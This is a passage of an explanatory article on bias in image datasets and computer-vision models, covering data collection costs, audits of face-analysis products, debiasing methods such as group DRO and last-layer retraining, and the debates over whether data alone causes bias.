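FHIBE's terms allow its use for testing models, and for training methods that detect or reduce bias, but forbid all other training. It would be too small for most training anyway, because its images were expensive to collect. Sony bought 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. It released just over a third of them, so each released image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal work and software cost another $450,000, which raises the cost per released image to about $74, not counting the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

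Even at GeoDE's $1.08 per image, a billion-image dataset the size of DataComp would cost over a billion dollars. Xiang and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to collect images this way on the scale that training requires. Test sets are far more affordable, because a few thousand well-chosen images can reveal a failure that training on scraped images helped cause.

### Face-analysis products after *Gender Shades*

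The best-known example of a test set that changed products is the one Buolamwini and Gebru built. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini used the same portraits of members of parliament to test the three original companies again, along with two others. These are the error rates for women with darker skin:

| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
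| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved a great deal within about 15 months. The two it hadn't named performed about as well as those three had at first, so general progress in the field is an unlikely explanation, and public embarrassment seems to have prompted the improvement.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better data. Microsoft said that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, collected new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. It made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The second audit also reused the portraits from the first, so a company could have tuned its system to similar pictures.

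If a company collects more faces, equal numbers from each group may not be the best target. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam and colleagues trained face-recognition models on different racial mixes. Models trained only on African faces had less bias than models trained on a balanced set, and mixes that leaned towards African faces also gave more equal results. This fits the scaling law for groups, under which an extra example helps some groups more than others. But bias here means the difference between groups, which also shrinks if a model gets worse at the faces it used to recognise best.

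### Repairing and withdrawing old datasets

Some datasets contained offensive material, a problem that rebalancing could not fix. Torralba had helped to make Tiny Images, about 80 million thumbnails that a program gathered by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database. The nouns included racist and sexist slurs, which became labels. After Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane drew attention to this in 2020, Torralba and his co-creators withdrew the dataset and asked people to delete their copies. They explained that the dataset was too large, and its 32-by-32-pixel images too small, to check by eye.

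ImageNet took its categories from the same dictionary, but its makers chose to repair the dataset. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues reviewed its 2,832 categories of people and marked 1,593 as unsafe because the words were offensive or could be in some contexts. Many of the others described traits that a photograph can't show, such as being a philanthropist. Only 158 categories were both safe and easy to picture. The repair made little difference to most published results because the usual 1,000-category subset has almost no categories of people.

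Withdrawal is seldom complete. CIFAR-10, one of the most widely used small datasets, consists of images from Tiny Images and remains in use. Xiang and colleagues found that makers had withdrawn seven of 27 datasets of people used to test fairness, mostly without an explicit reason, and note that withdrawn datasets go on circulating inside others. Withdrawal also makes research harder to repeat. Recht and colleagues drew their new 2019 test set for CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, so nobody could now repeat that experiment from an official copy.

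### Rebalancing web data

Commissioning a billion photographs is too expensive, so developers of large models mostly have to use images from the web and change the mix. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues tested this approach most thoroughly in *CLIP the Bias* (2024), training more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image–text pairs each.

They looked at two kinds of bias that balancing might fix. Representation bias here means unequal numbers of men and women. Association bias, which they measure as a difference in percentages, is 8 percentage points if 9% of the men in a dataset and 1% of the women are pilots.

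Their algorithm dropped about 10% of the examples to even out the numbers of men and women and remove the link between gender and occupation. Another version also removed links between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. These links matter because a model could learn that cockpits look like machines and that machines go with men, and so connect pilots with men even if the pictures of pilots are balanced.

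The researchers measured representation bias by giving the models ordinary ImageNet pictures and checking whether the outputs favored the label "man" or "woman". They measured association bias by comparing how strongly the models linked pictures of men and women with each occupation.

Balancing reduced both kinds of bias. Training on more of the original data reduced neither, and even strengthened the links with occupations. Using the longer list of related things reduced representation bias further but left association bias worse than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

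A model's general preference for "man" or "woman" depended mostly on the data it saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. A developer could therefore correct this preference by ending training with a short stage of balanced data. The links between gender and occupations changed gradually, in line with how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came first or last, so a short final stage would leave most of them in place.

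Balancing also tended to make the models better at classifying images and worse at matching images with captions. With a newer design and a filter that removed badly matched captions, balancing slightly improved both: accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77% to 77.5%, and success at finding the right caption rose from 86% to 87%. These results weaken the usual objection that balancing reduces accuracy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that balancing alone is not enough to make a model behave fairly in use.

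### Keeping captions in other languages

Gender is easier to balance than geography, because web data contain plenty of men and women but few pictures from poorer countries. Judging by the counts by language, developers make that shortage worse when they keep only English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget and colleagues (2024) trained models with and without this filter, and the English-only models did worse on pictures from poorer households and on tests of cultural knowledge.

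The English-only models did better on ImageNet and COCO, however. A developer who judged a dataset by these two standard benchmarks would see only evidence that the filter worked, and would keep it. An overall error rate can hide poor results for a small group in a similar way, but here the benchmarks contain hardly any of the group. The researchers' fairly simple solution was to train on captions in all languages first and finish with English ones. This improved cultural understanding without lowering the standard scores.

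The order of training helps here, as it did with the general preference for "man" or "woman". But if a country has few photographs online in any language, removing a filter won't supply more.

Filling such gaps with generated images could correct a country's share of a dataset while repeating the same few views of the country. Basu and colleagues prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION data, for pictures from particular countries. The pictures looked realistic but showed far less variety than real photographs.

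## Correcting for skew during training

A developer can change how the model learns instead of rebalancing the data. These methods differ mainly in what must be known about the data beforehand. One of the oldest needs only the name of the dataset each image came from, but most need a label for each example's group.

### Separating a dataset's bias from what datasets share

When Khosla and colleagues pooled four datasets in 2012, the resulting car classifier did worse than classifiers trained on one dataset each. Their remedy was to pool the datasets but let each keep its own quirks. In a support vector machine, each number in an image's description has a weight, and a positive weighted total means "car". In their version, the weights for dataset i are

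w_i = w + Δ_i

where w is the same for every dataset and Δ_i is the bias of dataset i. Training finds the w and Δ_i that minimise

½‖w‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Δ_i‖² + C₁ Σ h(w) + C₂ Σ h(w_i)

For an image with description x, h(w) is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), where y is 1 if the image contains a car and −1 if it doesn't. It is zero when the classifier is right by a comfortable margin and grows as the classifier gets worse. The four terms do the following:

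- ½‖w‖² keeps the shared weights small, which gives a wide margin between cars and other things.
- (λ/2) Σ ‖Δ_i‖² keeps each dataset's weights close to the shared ones. If λ is huge, every Δ_i shrinks to zero and the method becomes ordinary pooling. If λ is zero, each dataset can have an unrelated classifier.
- C₁ Σ h(w) makes the shared weights work on images from all the datasets without help from any Δ_i.
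- C₂ Σ h(w_i) makes each dataset's own weights work on its own images. Caltech-101's preference for cars in side view can then go into its Δ_i instead of into w.

The classifier uses w alone for a new dataset, whose bias is unknown. Khosla and colleagues tested this on five kinds of object, training on three datasets and testing on the fourth. Average precision was higher than with ordinary pooling, by 2.8 points for classification but only 0.7 points for detection. They report a gain in 24 of 25 classification cases. Five objects and four datasets make only 20 separate tests, so the other five cases are presumably averages.

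The Δ_i seem to capture bias. Khosla and colleagues used them to predict which dataset an image came from, and each dataset's own Δ_i was the best at identifying its images, although nobody had trained the Δ_i to tell datasets apart.

The method requires several datasets that contain the same object, and it can remove only biases that differ between them. If photographers everywhere center the car in the frame, w will include that bias.

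### Weighting groups equally

Most later methods divide the data into groups by combining the correct answer with an attribute that a model might use as a shortcut. Researchers then judge a model by its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever group it does worst on. The same four benchmarks appear in many papers:

| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
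| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither | Words such as "never" | 1,521 pairs, of 206,175 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group, such as women or Muslims | 12,731 toxic comments that mention no group, of 269,038 |

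In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the artificial dataset Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds from another dataset.

The simplest correction is to give small groups more weight. With N training examples in k groups, each example in a group of size n_g gets the weight

N / (k × n_g)

so that every group has the same total weight. For CelebA, the group sizes in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give these weights:

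| Group | Images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 0.57 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 0.61 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 1.8 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 29 |

Suppose a classifier labels every man "not blond" and makes no other mistakes. Its weighted error rate is 25%, but its ordinary error rate is only 0.9%, so training to minimize ordinary error does little to correct it.

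A developer can get a similar effect by drawing examples from each group equally often, or by discarding examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. For CelebA, discarding leaves 5,548 images, about 3% of the total.

All these versions need a group label for every training example. Reweighting can also fail because a large neural network can fit nearly every training image. Once the error on a blond man's photograph is close to zero, multiplying it by 29 makes no difference. The weights on examples matter only if regularisation, such as ending training early or penalising large parameters in the network, stops the network from fitting the data so closely. When Idrissi and colleagues used weak regularisation, group reweighting lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy on average over the four benchmarks, while discarding examples lost 1.5.

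### Training for the worst group

A small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard, so weights based on size alone can be wrong. Sagawa and colleagues instead trained networks to minimise the error on whichever group is doing worst at the time. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ is its loss on one example, and the sum covers the examples in group g. If the worst group's average loss is 0.2, the average loss on any mix of these groups is at most 0.2. This bound is useful when nobody knows what mix the model will be used on.

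The algorithm gives each group a weight and updates the weights throughout training. A group with a high loss gains weight, so its examples have more influence on the next changes to the network.

Sagawa and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy for three ways of training, with regularisation tuned for each:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
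| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's lead over reweighting on CelebA could be due to chance, since both scores have standard errors of more than two points. Its lead on MultiNLI is much too large to be explained that way. Group DRO's average accuracy was one to four points lower than that of ordinary training.

Like reweighting, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the model later classifies. It also needs strong regularisation. With the usual settings, the CelebA network fitted the training images perfectly, and its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Another weakness is that a group whose photographs are too blurry to classify will always have the highest loss, so improving results for any other group does not lower the loss that group DRO minimises.

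### Removing an attribute from the features

Another approach is to prevent the model from using a protected attribute, such as gender or race, by removing it from the network's internal description of each input. In adversarial removal, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from that description. The main network learns to do its own task while making the adversary fail:

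min_θ max_φ [ task loss(θ) − λ × adversary's loss(θ, φ) ]

The main network has parameters θ, and the adversary has parameters φ. The weight λ determines how much removing the attribute matters compared with doing the task. To train the adversary, developers need training examples labeled with the attribute.

Removing an attribute conflicts with accuracy whenever the attribute is related to the answer. In CelebA's training images, 24.2% of the women but only 2.0% of the men are blond. If the description contains no trace of gender, the classifier has to call the same share of men and women blond. It makes the fewest errors by calling 24.2% of the men blond, which mislabels about 15,100 of them. The error rate on the whole dataset is then at least 9.3%, compared with about 5% for ordinary training. Requiring only that the description reveal nothing about gender *among people with the same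 hair colour* avoids this conflict.

Even when the adversary fails to predict gender, the information may still be present, and a stronger network might recover it. Similarly, a low score in dataset classification may only mean that the classifier is weak.

FLAC penalises the mutual information between the description and the attribute directly, without the contest. It doesn't need attribute labels on the training images, because it uses a separate model already trained to recognise the attribute. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) set the strength of this penalty between 100 and 30,000, depending on the dataset, in *VB-Mitigator*, a comparison of 12 methods, so a developer with new data may have to do a lot of tuning.

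### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the features it needs and still use them poorly. An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but it reached 93.7% on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. It had learned to recognise the birds, but it also gave a lot of weight to the background.

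The last layer of a network sets how much each feature counts towards the answer, so they replaced only that layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Take a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each benchmark. The method needs group labels only for the held-out examples, and fitting the new layer takes minutes.

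Retraining the last layer can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that earlier layers sometimes do discard information, and they improved worst-group accuracy by using features from every layer. Some biases also lie in the earlier layers. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

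Some researchers had reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data, which seemed to make group labels unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the balance of both sets. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. In the earlier work on Waterbirds, the held-out examples came from a validation set that was already more balanced, so the benefit came mostly from retraining the last layer on better-balanced data.

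### How much the complex methods add

Idrissi and colleagues gave each method the same number of attempts to find good settings, and plain balancing did nearly as well as group DRO:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
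| Discarding down to the smallest group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks it averages 81.3%, the same as reweighting and slightly less than discarding. Only about 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so the problem is fairly mild and balancing is a drastic way to correct it. Discarding pairs until every group is the size of the smallest removes more than 95% of them.

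Ordinary training also did far better here than in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues, with 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.8%, probably because Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely for good settings. But their search used group labels, because they kept whichever version had the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost 10 to 24 points.

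This matters most for methods that supposedly work without group labels. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. According to results collected in *SAGE* (2026), its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when developers have group labels for the validation data and 40.6% when they don't. Class labels may be a partial substitute. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained over 10,000 models and found that choosing the version with the best accuracy on its worst *class*, such as "blond", works surprisingly well without group labels.

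Larger comparisons also favour simple methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods. The four that did consistently well were group DRO, two kinds of plain balancing and a method that retrains the last layer on balanced classes. Bell and colleagues also found that benchmarks rank the methods differently. In one set of published results, last-layer retraining with balanced groups came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a dataset of animals, plants and objects in varied settings.

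The 2025 comparison by Sarridis and colleagues covers more recent methods. These are the worst-group accuracies for seven of the 12:

| Method | Needs attribute labels for training | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
| Separate last layer for each attribute value | Yes | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| BAdd | Yes | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
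| EnD | Yes | 54.6% | 94.7% | 47.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
| FLAC | No | 84.3% | 91.1% | 62.6% |
| MAVias | No | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |

BAdd feeds information about the attribute into training so that the network doesn't have to learn it. EnD adjusts how similar the network's descriptions of different groups are. MAVias uses other AI models to list possible shortcuts, then trains the network to rely on them less.

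Group DRO probably scored poorly because of its settings. Sarridis and colleagues penalised large weights only lightly for group DRO, at the level that had already failed for Sagawa and colleagues, but 10,000 times as heavily for Just Train Twice. They also used a different version of CelebA, so their scores on it aren't comparable with earlier ones. They didn't include plain balancing, so the table doesn't show whether the newer methods beat it.

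### Missing examples and unnamed attributes

Reweighting multiplies the influence of examples already collected, so it cannot help a group that has none. Yang and colleagues treat missing groups as a separate problem from imbalance, and found that existing methods help with some kinds of skew but not others. Last-layer retraining is a partial exception, because a network can learn to recognise waterbirds without seeing one on land. Retraining the last layer still requires a few images of waterbirds on land.

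Extra weight also has limited effect when a group has only a handful of examples. In one of the group DRO models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, accuracy on the largest group was 1.0 point lower on test images than on training images. For the smallest group, which had 56 training images, the gap was 15.4 points. The network had partly memorised those images, and extra weight can't make them more varied. The make-up of a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that altering the make-up of CelebA's smallest group reduced one leading method's worst-group accuracy by about 34.7%.

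These corrections may be the wrong way to address geographic gaps in image datasets. Bell and colleagues applied three of them to Dollar Street's household photographs, with world regions as the groups, and worst-group accuracy was between 58.7% and 59.3% for all three. By their measure, shortcuts were not the main difficulty in that dataset. A model trained on very few images of clay stoves, for example, needs more of them.

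Correcting for one attribute can also leave others untouched. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. A network that can no longer rely on the background can still rely on the object. EnD scored 94.7% on Waterbirds, which has one shortcut, but 47.5% on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues say drops like this occur because the methods were designed for a single attribute.

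## Whether any collection effort can remove bias

Better data collection and corrective training have each reduced particular biases, but neither has eliminated bias. Researchers disagree about why. Some think nobody has yet collected good enough data. Others think that the models are part of the problem, that an unbiased dataset is impossible to define, or that some people are better off left out of datasets.

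### Yann LeCun's case for fixing the data

PULSE, a program by researchers at Duke University, turns a tiny, blocky picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches the faces that the image generator StyleGAN can produce for one that matches the tiny picture when shrunk to the same size. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the program has to pick one. In a demonstration put online in June 2020, it turned a tiny picture of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man.

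Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data, writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (Synced, 2020). StyleGAN had been trained on mostly white faces from Flickr. LeCun said that if the same system had been trained on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African.

LeCun expanded on the argument over the next few days, in messages that Andrey Kurenkov collected in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020). Until a few years earlier, most systems had relied on hand-designed features, which could easily suit some people better than others. Modern networks learn features from raw pixels. In LeCun's view, choosing one standard network over another doesn't favour any kind of person, which leaves the data as the main source of bias. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category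 during training.

There is good evidence for part of this. Chest X-ray models did worse on whichever sex was missing from their training images, even when the network was the same. PULSE's creators also suspected that StyleGAN's training data was a source of bias. When they trained their system on a more diverse dataset, it got race right 79% to 90% of the time, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

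The Senegal example shows that changing the data can change the result, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from a slightly different set of components. He argued that StyleGAN can produce diverse faces but PULSE's search fails to find them (Clark, 2020). To separate the effect of the search method from that of the generator, researchers would have to try several search methods on one generator and one search method on several generators.

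A small calculation shows how much can depend on the method. Suppose 70% of the faces that fit a tiny picture have light skin, with a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 30% have dark skin, with a brightness of 0.3. The program must choose a brightness:

- If training penalises the square of the error, the best choice is the average, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.
- If training penalises the plain size of the error, the best choice is the median, 0.8.
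- If the program picks a face at random from those that fit, it shows dark skin 30% of the time.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi made a similar point on Twitter, but predicted that penalising the plain error would produce more black faces. In this example it produces none. El Mhamdi was right that the choice of penalty matters, but it can have the opposite effect.

LeCun's own remedy, equalising the categories, also makes data and algorithm harder to separate. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that equalising them is itself an algorithmic choice. Developers can do it either by discarding data or by reweighting it during training.

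### Causes other than the data

Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied to LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," as quoted in the AI Incident Database. LeCun answered that he had been talking about this particular system and had never called data the only cause. The other causes he listed were the features, the model's architecture, its training objective and how people use it.

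The two therefore agreed more about the causes of bias than the tone of their exchange suggests. But Gebru was talking about harms, and a system can do harm even if its data isn't skewed. PULSE would still invent a face if it had been trained on a perfectly balanced collection. A police officer who used it to sharpen a blurry photo of a suspect would get a picture of somebody who may not exist.

A prejudice in the data can reverse in the model instead of reappearing. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows this with a standard economic model of discrimination. Suppose managers judge applicants by an interview that leaves no record, and the interview score, from 0 to 10, predicts performance exactly. They hire white applicants who score at least 5 and Black applicants who score at least 7. If scores are spread evenly, the white employees average 7.5 and the Black employees 8.5. A model trained on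 these employees to predict performance from race and the written application will then rate a Black applicant higher than a white one with the same application.

This works only if the company measures performance fairly. If the label is the managers' opinion, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, the model will learn their prejudice instead.

Sara Hooker's *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021) makes the fullest case against blaming only the data. Hooker accepts that data matter, but points out that fixes such as reweighting require a developer to know beforehand which attributes will cause trouble, and to have labels for those attributes and every proxy for them. Choosing a better model may take less work than collecting all those labels.

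The choices Hooker discusses include how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the model. The limit protects people's privacy, but it also makes it harder for a model to learn about a group with few examples, because the model needs to learn a lot from each one.

### What compression does to rare cases

Compression is a design choice that developers make after settling on a dataset, usually so that a model can run on a phone. One method, pruning, deletes most of a network's weights. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to pick out blond people in CelebA and deleted between 30% and 99% of the weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to make sure that any differences weren't due to chance.

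Deleting 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the extra mistakes fell unevenly. In this table, the rates after pruning follow from the percentage changes that Hooker and colleagues report:

| Mistake | Full network | 95% of weights deleted | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a man blond who isn't | 0.93% | 1.39% | +50% |
| Calling a woman blond who isn't | 4.12% | 4.38% | +6% |
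| Missing a blond man | 62.7% | 67.9% | +8% |
| Missing a blond woman | 19.1% | 26.8% | +40% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where the relative increase was far larger for men. They link this to scarcity, since blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. But both increases are below half a percentage point. The share of blond people the network missed rose much more after pruning, by nearly eight points for women and about five for men. The network had already missed almost two-thirds of the blond men before pruning.

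The experiment supports Hooker's main point, because the errors shifted between groups even though the data stayed the same. It doesn't show that the rarest group always loses the most accuracy.

Design choices can also undo some of the damage. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes an experiment by Blakeney and colleagues in which even gradual pruning increased bias. Further training with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, removed part of the increase.

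Pruning may help people find rare cases, because the images on which pruned and full networks usually disagree tend to show people with uncommon attributes. Hooker and colleagues suggest that developers check these images first, which requires no group labels.

### Gender in the colour of a photograph

Some skews are hard to remove because so much of a picture reveals them. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for all the "gender artefacts" in photographs, meaning cues that a classifier could use to tell whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They used COCO and Open Images, with gender as captions or annotators described it, and trained a new classifier for each altered version of the pictures.

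These are their results for COCO. The score is AUC, on which 50% is guessing.

| What the classifier received | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| List of which of 80 objects appear | 75.4% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| Background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
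| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
| White rectangle in place of the person, on black | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the picture | 58.0% |
| Position of the person's centre | 51.5% |

Average colour probably helps distinguish men from women because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and have lighter skin. Women take up 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. The classifiers associated men with action and women with standing still. Skateboards and ties were among the strongest predictors of men, and hair driers and handbags of women. Removing those objects from the list wouldn't have been enough, because even ten objects chosen at random gave a score of 58.0%.

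These cues also appear outside COCO. A classifier trained on COCO pictures with a rectangle over the person scored 60.7% on Open Images, close to the 63.3% scored by one trained on Open Images itself. The problem extends to medical imaging, where networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, as *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* recounts.

Meister and colleagues then examined an adversarially trained method that hides gender by deleting pixels. They found that 76.8% of the deleted pixels were in the background, and took this as a sign that the method mostly removes the wrong thing. But if people cover about 15% of a typical picture, deleting pixels at random would take about 85% from the background, so the method did target people somewhat more than chance would. It also deleted a fifth of the background on average, removing information that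 a model needs to recognise objects.

A model trained on these pictures isn't necessarily sexist. Most of the cues are weak, a score of 58% is only slightly better than chance, and a model with another task may never use them. Meister and colleagues don't claim that any of the cues does harm. They conclude that a developer can't delete gender from these pictures without deleting much of what they show. They recommend keeping the information, measuring results for men and women separately, and using methods that take the difference into account, such as a separate classifier for each group.

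Their experiments leave open whether someone could collect new pictures without the cues. Balancing one cue at a time quickly becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no cues make about a million combinations, and each would need pictures of both men and women. Random instructions, like those ObjectNet's photographers followed, would work better. If one coin toss decides whether each volunteer poses with a handbag or a skateboard, and another decides between a kitchen and a field, any link between gender and the object or setting is due to chance.

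The volunteers would still have different faces, hair and clothes, and such a collection would be far too expensive at web scale. It would also no longer show how often men and women really carry handbags, because a dataset can't both reproduce a real-world association and break it.

### Whether a neutral dataset is possible

Some researchers argue that no dataset is neutral, because someone has to choose what to include. *Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises Abeba Birhane's objection that people who talk of "fixing" bias assume there is a single correct pattern to find. Ignoring bias, trying to build an unbiased algorithm and modelling the data as they stand are all choices that reflect values.

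Dataset makers also have to choose categories. FairFace classifies people by race, and Buolamwini and Gebru classified them by skin type, but neither scheme is inherent in the photographs. Even when annotators agree on a category, a model may learn something else. Meister and colleagues suggest that a gender classifier may instead be predicting the gender of the person most likely to hold an umbrella. They also acknowledge that their own classifiers sort everyone into "male" or "female" and so legitimize a division that leaves some people out.

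Archives have a similar problem, because they can't keep everything. Archivists often write a collecting policy that states the archive's purpose and what it will accept. The policy doesn't make the archive neutral, but it lets outsiders see what is missing and argue for a change. A web-scale dataset, by contrast, usually contains whatever the crawler reached and the filters kept.

The argument against neutrality is right, but it doesn't imply that all datasets are equally biased or that nobody can measure the difference. Torralba and Efros had already conceded that "bias-free" means little without an observer and a task. Once a dataset's makers state its purpose, other people can test whether it represents the right cases.

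Suppose a company builds a pneumonia detector for adults in Danish emergency departments. It takes a random sample of 400 of these patients and finds that 20% had their X-rays taken lying down, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If only 4% of the training images show patients lying down, people who otherwise disagree about dataset bias can agree that the dataset misrepresents its target population.

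Even with a stated purpose, the company can compare only attributes that someone has recorded. Data that match the target may also still carry historical bias, as with photographs of chief executives. Pre-training collections have no single purpose, so this approach helps least with the largest datasets. For those, developers can test the finished model separately for each use.

People can also use a dataset's purpose to excuse bias that the purpose doesn't justify. *Linking Human And Machine Behavior* argues that some biases are acceptable if a task legitimately needs them, and gives the example of hiring firefighters, who must be able to lift heavy weights. That requirement leads to a preference for men, but it only justifies selecting for strength, not for gender. If nearly all the successful applicants in a dataset are men, a model may learn to reject a woman who can lift the weights.

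### When being included does harm

A company that wants to represent a group better needs data from people in that group. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports an allegation that Google sent contractors to major American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 Starbucks gift cards. Such photographs might well make a product more accurate for people with dark skin, but they would come from people in a poor position to refuse. Sony's consent procedure for FHIBE shows that a company can do better, though the procedure has drawbacks.

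Consent to a photograph still doesn't determine how people will use the finished system. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested an African-American man for theft after a face-recognition system misidentified him, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. More training images of Black faces might have prevented that error. But a more accurate system is also more useful for surveillance, so the police may use it more.

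Suppose a system used by the police names the wrong person in 2% of 1,000 searches, or 20 times. If better data cut the rate to 1% but the police then ran 3,000 searches, it would name the wrong person 30 times. Some people also object to correct matches, for example when the police use them to find out who attended a protest, and greater accuracy makes that problem worse.

Group labels create their own risks, because a record of someone's ethnicity or disability can leak, be wrong, or be used for a purpose the person never agreed to. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* adds that focusing on removing bias can distract from harms that may matter more.

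These are good reasons to ask permission and to limit what a system may do, but weaker reasons to leave people out of the data. Exclusion protects people only if nobody uses the system on them. A man whose face is in no training set can still walk past a camera connected to a face recognition system, and the system may be more likely to mistake him for someone else.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

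*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, separates the question of where bias arises from that of who is responsible for it. The 2020 exchange mixed the two. Experiments can answer factual questions such as how much of PULSE's tendency to produce white faces came from its training data, and whether pruning usually harms rare groups most.

Experiments cannot settle how much checking a researcher should do for the sake of strangers who may later use the code. LeCun said that bias was more a concern for engineers than for researchers, because it does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. Several researchers objected that engineers get their methods from research, which can be true even if LeCun is right.

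Other questions depend on values, even though they look factual. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* points out that formal definitions of fairness tend to conflict, so people have to decide which to put first. Suppose 80% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% in another. A perfect model approves exactly those applicants, so it makes no mistakes on either group but approves the first group more often. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to introduce mistakes. Better data would make the two percentages more precise, but it would not show whether the lender should prefer equal error rates or equal approval rates.

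The argument over inclusion in training datasets is partly empirical. Researchers can measure how often a face-recognition system is wrong and whether the police use it more when it improves, but whether the police should have such a system is a political decision.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

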